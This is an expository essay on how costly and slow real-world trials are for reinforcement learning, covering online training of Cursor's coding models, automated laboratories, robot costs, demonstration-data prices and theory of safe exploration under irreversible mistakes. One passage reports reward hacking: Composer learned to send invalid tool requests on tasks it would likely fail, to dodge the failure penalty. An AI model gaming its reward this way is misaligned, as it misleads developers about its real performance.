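A program with many users can get more trials than a robot fleet. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports over 400 million requests a day. Feedback on each suggestion arrives as soon as the programmer accepts or ignores it.

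The company trains the model on these reactions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by showing a suggestion only if $p$ is above 25 per cent. According to Jain, the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them.

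Cursor's training method is on-policy, so every update needs reactions to the current model. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows only 12 to 16 updates a day, even though the editor handles some 25 to 33 million requests in each cycle. At that rate, a learner that needed 10,000 updates in a row, as PPO might in a simulator, would take about two years. Cursor can work this way because its model can already write code and needs only adjustment.

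Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, takes about five hours to complete a cycle of training on real use, including tests to check that the new version is no worse. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the trained model's edits remained in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and that users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These figures come from Cursor itself. Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated coding environments, because it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

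Learning from so many users can also reinforce a fault quickly. At first, the training software discarded attempts in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Its developers fixed this by counting such requests as bad results.

Users now usually respond to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow to several hours or more as Composer takes on longer tasks. A faster model would not remove this delay, so when the reward depends on a person, software is a weaker counterexample to the premise that real-world trials are slow.

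### Laboratories that wait for chemistry

In an automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out and the result guides the next choice. Many of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the experiment that looks most informative or promising. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) used this method to mix dyes to match a target colour. Its six campaigns of 48 experiments took a little over 24 hours in total, or about five minutes per experiment, with nobody present. The dyes needed no long reaction, so the time per experiment depended on how fast the machines worked.

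If each experiment had needed a day for cells to grow, one campaign would have lasted 48 days. Running eight cultures at a time would have cut this to six days, but the software would have had to choose all eight before any of them had finished, so it might have needed more than 48 experiments to reach the same result. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement in which one experiment waits in a queue for equipment while another goes ahead.

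Faster thinking does not speed up physical trials by the same amount. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a catalyst project in which people spent 34.7 hours on the reasoning for 160 experiments, while an AI agent needed about one hour. The number of experiments completed in a given time only doubled, presumably because the chemistry and measurements still took as long as before. The paper also mentions a project in which GPT-5 worked with a remote laboratory to improve the production of proteins without living cells. It ran for six rounds, far fewer than a simulated robot completes in a minute.

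Laboratories need so few rounds because they usually adjust a handful of settings instead of a large network. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of published results, found that the advantage of letting software choose the experiments peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 50 to 100 experiments for five variables.

A laboratory can also avoid waiting for the final result. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) describes software that uses measurements from the middle of an experiment to decide what to do next. Over a wide range of scenarios, it found good solutions sooner and better ones overall. In battery research, models can predict a cell's lifetime from early measurements of its voltage and capacity, so the next round can begin long before the battery wears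 out. A learned prediction then replaces part of each trial, and an error in that prediction can misdirect all the later rounds.

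## What real trials cost

A battery test can run for a month and cost little if nobody has to watch it, while a robot arm can wreck an expensive gripper in less than a second. The cost of a trial is therefore separate from the time it takes. It has five parts:

$$c = c_{\text{hardware}} + c_{\text{resets}} + c_{\text{supervision}} + c_{\text{damage}} + c_{\text{lost use}}$$

The hardware cost is the robot's purchase price, spread over its working life, plus the wear from practice. The cost of resets and supervision is mostly wages. Damage adds the cost of repairs, and lost use is the income the robot could have earned by working instead of practising. Ten robots may finish training almost ten times as fast as one, but the training costs no less, because together they still have to complete the same number of trials.

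In *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, an early systematic account, Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013) describe real experience as tedious to obtain, expensive and often hard to reproduce. For example, a robot learning table tennis cannot even return to exactly the same starting state. Designing rewards that guide a robot to success in few trials adds a lot of manual work. They still thought that simulation alone could not usually replace real trials, because small modelling errors add up in fast-moving tasks.

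### Cheaper robots that still wear out

Hardware has become much cheaper since then. In *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, Plappert (2026) lists the parts of a complete system with an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and a controller for steering the arm by hand. The system cost less than €5,000 before tax and computing, including €3,403 for the arm. At OpenAI, where he worked on robots until 2020, a comparable tabletop system cost roughly ten times as much and the work needed about 20 people.

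Even an expensive robot arm costs little per trial if it is used heavily. *Why Cost Tracking Matters*, a guide from the vendor Robotics Center, spreads the price of a $50,000 arm over three years, or about $45 a day. If the arm completed a trial every 15 seconds for eight hours a day, its purchase price would come to about 2.3 cents per trial.

The cost of wear is harder to estimate. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) warns that a robot's contact with objects eventually wears out any experimental setup. Worn parts, like the Atari robot's gears, also move differently from new ones, so a policy can perform worse even though its weights haven't changed.

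### Putting the cube back

Resetting a robot can take more effort than the trial before it. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a small four-legged robot that had to be upright and away from the edge of its practice area before each trial. To get upright, the robot either ran a fixed sequence of movements or waited for a person to stand it up. The person could be very quick because the robot was so compact, but had to stay nearby. The software sometimes detected the end of a reset too early, so the researchers had to write a filter for the false starts.

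A robot can also learn to reset its own surroundings. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains one policy to do the task and another to return to the start, and it stops a trial when a return starts to seem unlikely. Its experiments were in simulation, and it counted all manual resets as equally bad. On a real robot, picking up a dropped cube takes much less time and money than replacing a broken cup.

In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the time lost to failures and resets on a small home-built arm. One policy put a cube in a tray and another took it out again, so each successful trial set up the next. Neither policy was learning during the tests. In the first ten-minute session, six of 11 trials succeeded, and the failures took up 56 per cent of the trial time. The arm also needed a reset that its designers had not expected. The placing policy failed all five trials that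 began wherever the arm had stopped, but the problem went away when the arm spent about five seconds returning to its usual pose first.

They propose that software should choose what to practise by subtracting costs from the expected improvement. A trial's score would be

$$G - \lambda_t\,t - \lambda_w\,w - \lambda_h\,h$$

where $G$ is the gain in skill, $t$ the time taken, $w$ the distance the joints travel (a stand-in for wear) and $h$ the number of times a person has to step in. The weights $\lambda$ express how much the owner minds each of these. For policies that no longer learn, a success takes the place of the gain.

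The weights matter because, at rough prices, a failed trial costs far less than human help. At $45 for an eight-hour day, a 48-second failure costs about 7.5 cents on the expensive arm. Two minutes of help from someone paid $40 an hour costs $1.33, as much as 18 such failures. The arm should therefore keep trying unless its chance of success is below about 6 per cent. In later sessions, Telrandhe and Sharma tested a rule of calling for help after two failures in a row. It saved no robot time and needed twice as many interventions per success, although five sessions are too few to be conclusive. Failures did not come in runs, and the arm placed the cube in eight of 13 attempts made right after a failure. Telrandhe and Sharma have not yet tested the cost-based rule on the arm.

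### One person per robot

The need for human supervision has fallen less than the price of hardware. *How to Train Your Robot* (2021) reported that most robot-learning experiments still used one robot with one person closely watching it, and that adding a person for every extra robot was impractical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) found that successful learning on real robots was still much rarer than training in simulation and transferring the policy directly. It says that real trials need automatic resets and safe ways to explore, and that the only alternative so far is to have people do both jobs. Less fragile robots would help too. The fleets of 16 and 96 robots described earlier show that many robots can practice at once, but they also had operators.

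Preventing damage costs money even when nothing breaks. A safety enclosure for a fast, strong robot arm costs $1,000 to $8,000, according to Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*. People also cause accidents. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) mentions operators who forget they are controlling a robot and make a sudden movement it cannot handle.

How much useful work a robot gives up to practise depends on what else it could be doing. In The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*, the general manager of a Beijing training centre said that fewer than 5 per cent of the 23,000 humanoid robots China shipped in the first half of 2026 could do practical work on a production line. The rest give up very little useful work when they practise.

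### No internet of robot movements

Demonstrations can replace many trials, but robotics has no ready-made supply of them comparable to the text available for training language models. Potter cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text exist, a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in September 2026 that the largest open set of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, held only 3,500 hours.

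Companies have much more data than is publicly available. *Take Ten-Thousand*, Chen's essay on China's data industry, reports that Generalist AI had a thousand workers record over 250,000 hours of data in six months. The workers wore devices that made their hands move like a robot's, so the company did not need a robot for each worker.

Recording with real robots is slower. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a centre in Wuhan that cost 200 million yuan ($29 million). Its 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots and produce about 100 usable hours of recordings a day. If all 70 work each day, each usable hour takes 5.6 hours of labour, not counting staff who check and label the recordings. The centre could still match the size of ABC-130K in 35 days, so open data is scarce partly because those who pay for recordings keep them.

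Robot training data is expensive because of the labour it takes to produce. At a test site in California, an operator uses robot arms to pour coffee, then tips it back into the pot by hand and starts again. He deletes the attempts in which he spills. His employer, Encord, charges up to $1,000 an hour for such data, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026). Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, an investor's overview, puts remote operation at over $100 an hour. 易's *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026), a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives lower prices for China, and much lower ones for recordings made without a robot. The dollar figures below assume 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

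| Type of data | Price or cost per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms steered by Encord's operators | up to $1,000 | Los Angeles Times |
| Remote operation, investor's estimate | over $100 | Wing |
| Remote operation in China | 500–1,000 yuan ($72–145) | 易 |
| Portable recording without a robot | 100–300 yuan ($15–43) | 易 |
| Head-camera video, raw | about 100 yuan ($15) | Chen |
| Head-camera video, made usable | 500–700 yuan ($72–101) | Chen |

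### Head cameras and wired fingers

The cheaper methods use less expensive equipment. *AoE* (2026), which presents a system for recording people at work, estimates that remote operation takes more than $50,000 of equipment per person. Handheld grippers with cameras cost $300 to $800, and headsets or motion-capture gloves cost more than $2,000. Plappert's desk setup shows that remote operation can cost far less than $50,000 if one arm is enough.

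*How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that one supplier, Micro1, receives more than 160,000 hours of head-camera video a month from about 4,000 people. Another supplier told Yang that only about half of what it receives is usable. In The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, the head of a Singapore robotics company said that five minutes or less of each hour is useful, because video does not record how hard a hand presses.

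The price of a usable hour depends heavily on these estimates. If raw video costs 100 yuan an hour and half of it is usable, a usable hour costs 200 yuan. If only five minutes of each hour are usable, it costs 1,200 yuan, more than 易 reports for remote operation of a real robot. 易 also distinguishes the time recorded, the time the platform approves and the time the customer accepts, so suppliers and buyers may be counting different hours. 易 tried the work for half an hour and earned less than 10 yuan, while renting the equipment costs at least 19 yuan a day.

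Sensors on the hand can record some of what video misses. In Ginger River's *The People Teaching China's Robots to Work*, a worker squeezed a toothpaste tube 240 times while electrodes on five fingers and a forearm measured pressure and muscle activity. Business Today's *Humans are now training robots by doing household chores in China* describes similar work, in which people wore sensors on their fingers and wrist and had a daily quota of 160 samples. One student interviewed for the article earned 120 yuan for a day shift, and many workers left within weeks.

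Training on more human video improves robots, but each further gain costs more. 易 reports that the average progress of Nvidia's GR00T 2 model on 72 tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent as its developers increased the human video in its training from none to over 400,000 hours. In an earlier project, EgoScale, Nvidia trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video and found that their error on new human data fell by about the same amount each time the number of hours doubled. At 500 yuan per usable hour, going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours would cost 500,000 yuan, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 would cost 5 million for about the same reduction in error.

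### The simulator's bill

A real robot can practise with a shop-bought Rubik's cube, but it can take an engineer several weeks to build a simulated cube that twists and turns like a real one. Soft toys, food and cloth are even harder to simulate, whereas a real robot can practise with whatever objects are at hand.

Engineers also have to tune the task's rewards. Understanding AI describes a 2017 project that tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The robot learned nothing when it was rewarded only for finishing the job. With intermediate rewards, which take a lot of labour to design, it learned in 50 hours but hammered awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and hammered better. A small amount of human data can therefore save work in simulation too.

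Checking whether the result works requires the real robot again. If a policy succeeds in a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent trials, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the true rate is usually within about two standard errors. At a success rate of 50 per cent, 100 trials leave a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, and 5,000 trials reduce it to about 1.4. At 15 seconds each, those 5,000 trials take almost 21 robot-hours. A team on either route needs a final test, but engineers who keep adjusting a simulator may need a real test after each change to find out whether it helped.

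The simulator saves some of this money later. If engineers change the robot's software, their old recordings may no longer fit it, and people have to collect new ones, whereas a simulator can generate replacements overnight. According to Understanding AI, the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of robot movements in 94,200 simulated environments, more hours than all of ABC-130K. The institute used only rigid and hinged objects, which simulators handle well.

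### Pricing the two routes

In the invented task used earlier, one robot needed 100,000 real trials, or about 417 robot-hours. The simulated route took two weeks of engineering, 2.8 hours of computing and 8.3 robot-hours of fine-tuning. Robotics Center's *How Much Does Robot Data Collection Cost in 2026?* puts a trained operator at $25 to $50 an hour and a senior engineer at $60 to $100. The calculation below uses $40 for the operator, $80 for the engineer and $45 for each eight-hour day of the expensive arm. It assumes 80 working hours in the two weeks and $5 an hour for a graphics processor, and it leaves out repairs and lost use.

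With a person beside the robot all the time, the real route costs about $16,700 in wages and $2,300 in hardware, or 19 cents per trial. Nearly all of the simulated route's $6,800 goes to the engineer. The outcome depends mainly on how many robots each person can look after:

| Robots per person | Real route | Simulated route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19,000 | $6,800 |
| 4 | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| 10 | $4,000 | $6,500 |

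Adding robots without reducing the supervision each one needs therefore saves time but no money. At the Chinese price for remote operation, 417 hours would cost $30,000 to $60,000, though that price also includes processing and the seller's profit. Hong's premise that reality is expensive to query holds for a robot with its own attendant, but it is much weaker for robots that can practise mostly alone. (A simulator that took one day to set up would be cheaper than the real route in every row.)

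Reusing a simulator saves money after fewer tasks than it saves time. With one person looking after ten robots, two tasks cost about $8,000 to learn on real robots and $6,600 with the simulator, provided the second task needs no new modelling. The simulator is cheaper from the second task on, whereas ten robots had to learn nine tasks before it saved any time. It stops being cheaper if each task requires more than about 49 hours of extra engineering, or about 233 hours with one person per robot.

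### Robots that earn while they learn

A robot can pay for its real trials by doing useful work while it learns. At the rates above, a robot with its own attendant would have to earn about $46 per hour of practice to cover its costs. If ten robots shared an attendant, each could cover its costs with less than $10 per hour. A robot with an untrained policy earns nothing, so the robot must start with enough knowledge to do some useful work.

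Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots need data before they can do useful work but would get the best data by doing that work. Levine suggested to Patel that robots begin with a narrow job, which they could start sooner, such as making coffee before running a whole coffee shop. He also expects people who work with robots to teach them along the way. His company found that once a model was good enough, a person could help it improve by telling it what to do next, such as putting a cup in the sink, without steering the arm.

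Remote operation is another way to begin, because the robot can do a job before it has learned how. In May 2026 a service called Gatsby cleaned an American home with a humanoid robot that an operator controlled from Mexico. Its co-founder told the Los Angeles Times that starting early gives the company more training, but that precise hand movements were still very difficult. The operator's wages remain part of the cost until the robot can do more of the work itself.

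The startup Shift offered to clean apartments in New York for free. Its human cleaners wore cameras in their caps, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics firms, so those sales would have to cover the cost of the cleaning.

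## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Some mistakes end the learner's practice or put part of the world permanently out of its reach, and later trials can't make up for them. By contrast, an owner can put a price on wages, worn gears and a scratched gripper, and practice continues once someone has paid.

### What a learner can still reach

A state is reachable from another if some policy eventually gets the learner there. An action is irreversible if the learner can no longer reach some state that it could reach before. Checking this only requires knowing whether the learner can return to the state where it took the action, because from there it can reach everything it could reach before.

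Taken literally, this makes almost every physical action irreversible, since metal worn off a gear, for example, does not come back. An irreversible action usually matters only if it also permanently lowers the reward the learner can reach. The extreme case is ruin, a state from which no policy can earn any more reward.

When a robot drops a cup and breaks it, the mistake is irreversible because no policy can restore that cup. But if there are eleven more in the cupboard, the robot can do its job as well as before.

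Suppose a robot drives into a narrow corner. If it needs ten minutes to back out, it has only lost time. If it can't back out at all, it can't reach anything outside the corner on its own, although a passer-by could free it in seconds. What the robot can reach therefore depends on whether outside help is included. A reset is a form of outside help, and a learner that is always reset after each trial cannot get stuck permanently.

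A robot whose battery runs flat in an empty field can no longer do anything to recover. Unless someone comes to recharge it, the failure is permanent, even though nothing is broken and recharging would cost only a few cents.

A costly or dangerous mistake is not necessarily irreversible. Wrecking a $50,000 robot arm is expensive, but the owner can reverse the loss by buying another. Danger is a chance of harm, so a robot may cross an icy yard fifty times without being damaged.

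### Why the usual guarantees need a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most exploration algorithms have strong guarantees only because their designers assume the environment is ergodic, meaning that every state can be reached from every other state under some policy. In such an environment, an agent can eventually recover from any mistake.

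The R-MAX algorithm shows why the assumption matters. It treats every action the learner doesn't yet know well as if it earned the largest possible reward, so the learner tries it. If the action turns out to be bad, the learner loses some reward but learns that the action is bad. This works well as long as the learner can leave the bad state. In a world with pits the learner can't leave, R-MAX is as likely to send it into an unexplored pit as anywhere else it hasn't tried.

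Theorists usually measure such losses as regret, which is the total reward of a reference policy minus the learner's. A learner succeeds if its average regret per step approaches zero, so it may make any number of mistakes provided they become rare enough. But a learner that makes one ruinous mistake loses all later rewards, so its regret grows at every step from then on.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward and the other to low reward, in both cases forever, and the learner has no way to tell which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and the learner picks the first action with probability $p$. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret is $p(T-1)$ if the first action leads to Hell and $(1-p)(T-1)$ if the second one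 does. Whatever $p$ is, at least one of these is $(T-1)/2$ or more, so no algorithm can have lower expected regret than this in both worlds, however much computing power it has.

Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that every state remains reachable, or that someone periodically resets the learner. A less obvious way to avoid it is to compare the learner only with the best policy from the state it has reached. By that standard, a learner permanently stuck in a bad state is performing perfectly if nothing it could do there would improve the outcome. Guaranteeing that a learner avoids such states requires more, such as prior knowledge of what is safe or someone to ask.

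### A hundred untested actions

Suppose a learner has 100 untested actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being ruinous. If it tries each of them once, its chance of surviving is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A learner that tries none of the 100 untried actions is certain to survive, but it never finds the good ones. Suppose one of them is better than the safe action the learner already knows, and the learner tries them in random order until it finds the better one. It succeeds about 63 per cent of the time and is ruined otherwise. Ignoring search time, the better action has to earn at least 1.6 times as much as the safe one to justify the risk.

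In a simulator that models the ruinous actions correctly, the same search would waste about one trial. If a hundred real robots tried one action each, about one would be lost, and the others could use what the fleet had learned. This considerable advantage depends on each robot's ruin affecting only that robot. A hundred trading programs in the same market don't have this protection if one of them can wreck it for the rest.

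In this example, an action that the learner has survived once is safe from then on. If every step carries a risk instead, even a tiny risk adds up. A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 72,000 steps an hour. With a one-in-a-million chance of ruin at each step, it has about a 7 per cent chance of ruin within the first hour and 82 per cent within the first day.

### Exploring only where there is a way home

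Moldovan and Abbeel let a robot explore only if it will probably be able to get home. Someone chooses a home state $s_0$ and a safety level $\delta$, such as 0.98. The robot follows an exploring policy $\pi_o$ until a recall at a random time $T$, when it is in some state $S_T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploring policy is safe if there is a return policy for which

$$\Pr\left(\text{the robot reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r\right) \ge \delta$$

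The probability of returning covers chance events, when the robot is recalled, and the robot's uncertainty about the world. A single return policy has to be good enough across all the worlds the robot considers possible. For example, if only one of two paths leads back and the robot cannot find out which, it has only an even chance of choosing the right one, even though a way back certainly exists.

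The condition applies to whole policies because a list of forbidden states would not be enough. A robot might cross a slippery patch once at an acceptable risk, but it will eventually fall if its policy is to keep crossing.

Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for every large case. Moldovan and Abbeel replace it with a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The software first calculates the best return policy and a cautious estimate of its chance of success from each state. It then looks for the exploring policy that should gain the most information while meeting the stricter condition, and repeats both calculations after every step. Any policy that passes is safe, but the method may also reject safe policies. In one small test, it overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

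The test used a simulated rover and real height measurements from a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. Instructions from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive, and no one can lift a stuck rover out. The table shows how much each version of the method reduced the uncertainty in the rover's map over 15,000 steps.

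| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the three rovers with one learned more than twice as much. No policy could guarantee a return. A simpler rule required a 98 per cent chance of return but assumed that the terrain matched the rover's average expectation, and it did as badly as having no rule.

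These results show that caution doesn't have to slow a learner down when the alternative is getting stuck. However, before the robot sets off, the method needs a realistic estimate of what the world might be like. If that estimate gives almost no weight to the real terrain, the calculated 98 per cent is meaningless. The method also needs a way to learn about a place without going there, such as the rover's cameras. The later *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, and its method also starts from a set of states already known to be safe.

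### Agents that have to try everything

A designer may have no such estimate and want a system that can learn to do well in any world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined a standard form of this goal. They consider every world whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in all of them, the value of its policy $\pi$ approaches the best possible value from its current position:

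$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{*}(h_{t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{t})\right] = 0$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, and $V$ is the expected discounted reward from then on. This standard is already lenient, since an agent in a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible within the trap.

Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent with no way left to harm itself would also have lost most of its ordinary abilities.

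To see why, imagine that the agent has pressed a certain button five times and never presses it again. Everything it has seen so far is consistent with a world in which the sixth press brings the maximum reward forever. In that world, the agent would remain far from optimal if it left the button alone, so an agent with the guarantee must eventually press it again. The same holds after the sixth press and every later one. The agent therefore tries every course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps returning. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

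The proof requires that the real world never offers permanent near-maximal reward, because an agent that already had this would have no reason to press the button. It puts no upper limit on how long the agent could last before it is destroyed. It also applies only to agents with this very demanding guarantee, which no practical robot has. An engineer who stops a robot's exploration once its gait is good enough gives up the guarantee of optimality in every possible world, but probably loses nothing of value.

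An agent that weighs probabilities can also stop exploring by itself. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns half the maximum reward. A second action might earn the maximum now, or from some unknown later step, or never. The second action is worth trying at the start because it has a 25 per cent chance of earning the maximum immediately. If it fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever earn the maximum is less than 1 per cent, and the agent does better by not trying it again. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

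### Asking someone who knows

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves its exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the chance of it handing over control falls to zero.

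Mentee was tested on a simulated 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps. The guarantee assumes that the agent's initial list of possible worlds and possible mentors includes the real ones. Even then, it doesn't rule out disaster, because Mentee can misjudge a situation and enter a trap when acting by itself.

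Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival itself the goal. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before, the learner's overall chance is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The learner never sees the probabilities of catastrophe and learns only from the mentor's choice of action, which it can request at any step. The goal is for the learner's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

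Their first result is that no algorithm can always do both. Suppose the learner faces a million situations, each described by a number between 0 and 1, and that this range has 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one says nothing about the other sections. The wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. If the learner asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have been perfectly safe. (These numbers are an illustration. The proof shows that the learner's chance approaches zero as the number of steps grows.)

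The second result is positive but needs two more assumptions. One is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes. The other is that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk growing at most in proportion to the distance between them. The algorithm normally follows its best guess about what the mentor would do. It asks for help if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked and the mentor chose the action it is now considering. This keeps wrong guesses rare and limits the harm each can do.

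If standing still is safe, a robot can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing. The 2025 paper therefore extends the result to a learner that must also earn reward in a world with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues proved that the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rarer. They divide the learner's regret into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the loss from acting worse in those states, and the same algorithm keeps both small.

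The trouble is how slowly the requests become rarer. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps with a request shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

The small four-legged robot that Lupu and colleagues built observes 24 numbers. With that many, and ignoring constants, a million steps would lower the bound only to 76 per cent, and reaching 10 per cent would take $10^{50}$ steps. This is a worst case, and a robot that started with recorded data might need far less help. But Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which is a major unsolved problem.

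All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor, so a learner that does as well as a reckless mentor is no safer than that mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use such a system for high-stakes tasks unless a nearly always safe mentor is available.

### Limits, reflexes and learned returns

Engineers usually protect robots without formal proofs of safety. The simplest way is to remove dangerous actions, as Smith and colleagues did when they restricted each joint of their walking robot to a narrow range. Such a limit works from the first step because it doesn't depend on anything the robot has learned. But it also prevents any good behaviour that needs movement outside the range, so engineers need to know roughly what range good behaviour requires.

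A protective reflex leaves the robot free to act until it gets close to trouble, then a fixed routine takes over, for instance by stopping the motors when a force sensor reads too high. For the robot in the empty field, a sensible reflex would turn it back when it had just enough charge left to get home. Turning back at 20 per cent charge every time would be too late far from the charger and needlessly cautious beside it.

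Such rules become harder to write as tasks grow more varied. *Leave no Trace* gives the example of a robot that should avoid hitting itself, except when clapping. Its method alternates between a policy for the task and one for returning to the start, and learns something like these rules from experience.

Before the robot carries out an action, a critic estimates how well the return policy would do afterwards. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability of getting back. If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the return policy takes control before the action is carried out. As the return policy improves, it can bring the robot back from more places, so the robot can explore further. The method normally uses 20 critics that start from different random weights, because a single critic could be badly wrong about a state it has never seen.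 With only one critic, the learner failed at pushing a puck to a target.

The experiments counted how often the simulated robot needed a reset from outside. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut these resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In the pushing task, where the arm could knock the puck out of reach, the learner eventually earned as much reward as one that was reset after every trial. It needed half as many resets but learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated runner on a cliff needed less than a tenth of the usual number of resets and earned more reward, perhaps because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

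Learning to return to the starting state also helped in a task with no risk of falling, which was to catch a ball in a cup. A learner without a return policy caught the ball once and then kept it there, since this earned the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch reliably. The learner with a return policy kept tipping the ball out and trying again.

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover and *Leave no Trace* both check whether the robot could get back, but *Leave no Trace* has no guarantee because it has to learn from its own mistakes which states it can return from. It can't learn to avoid a dangerous state before it has been in that state or a similar one. This is good enough for a puck that someone can put back a few hundred times, but it offers little protection if the first fall destroys the robot.

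### A single life

*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that get only one trial. Its example is a rescue robot fetching an object from a collapsed building. The robot may have data on the building from before the disaster, but it has none on the rubble, and nobody can reach it to help. It only has to succeed once, so it doesn't need a policy that works every time.

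The usual approach of pretraining a policy and fine-tuning it during the single trial works badly because the robot may be rewarded only at the end. Once it is stuck behind unfamiliar debris, it has no reward to guide it back to familiar situations. Chen and colleagues add a second network that learns to distinguish the robot's current experience from its earlier data. The robot earns extra reward for reaching states that resemble the earlier data, especially states where it had predicted high reward. In four simulated tasks, methods of this kind were 20 to 60 per cent more successful because they recovered faster from unfamiliar states.

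However, Chen and colleagues assume that the world is ergodic, so their robot can recover from any mistake by itself, even without resets. The results are evidence that a robot can get itself out of a corner, but they don't show how it would avoid a mistake it can't recover from, such as letting its battery go flat.

### Restoring the learner but not the world

A team can restore a robot's earlier policy from saved weights, but it has no similar backup of the kitchen where the robot works. If the robot breaks a cup, reloading the old weights restores its earlier behavior but does not repair the cup.

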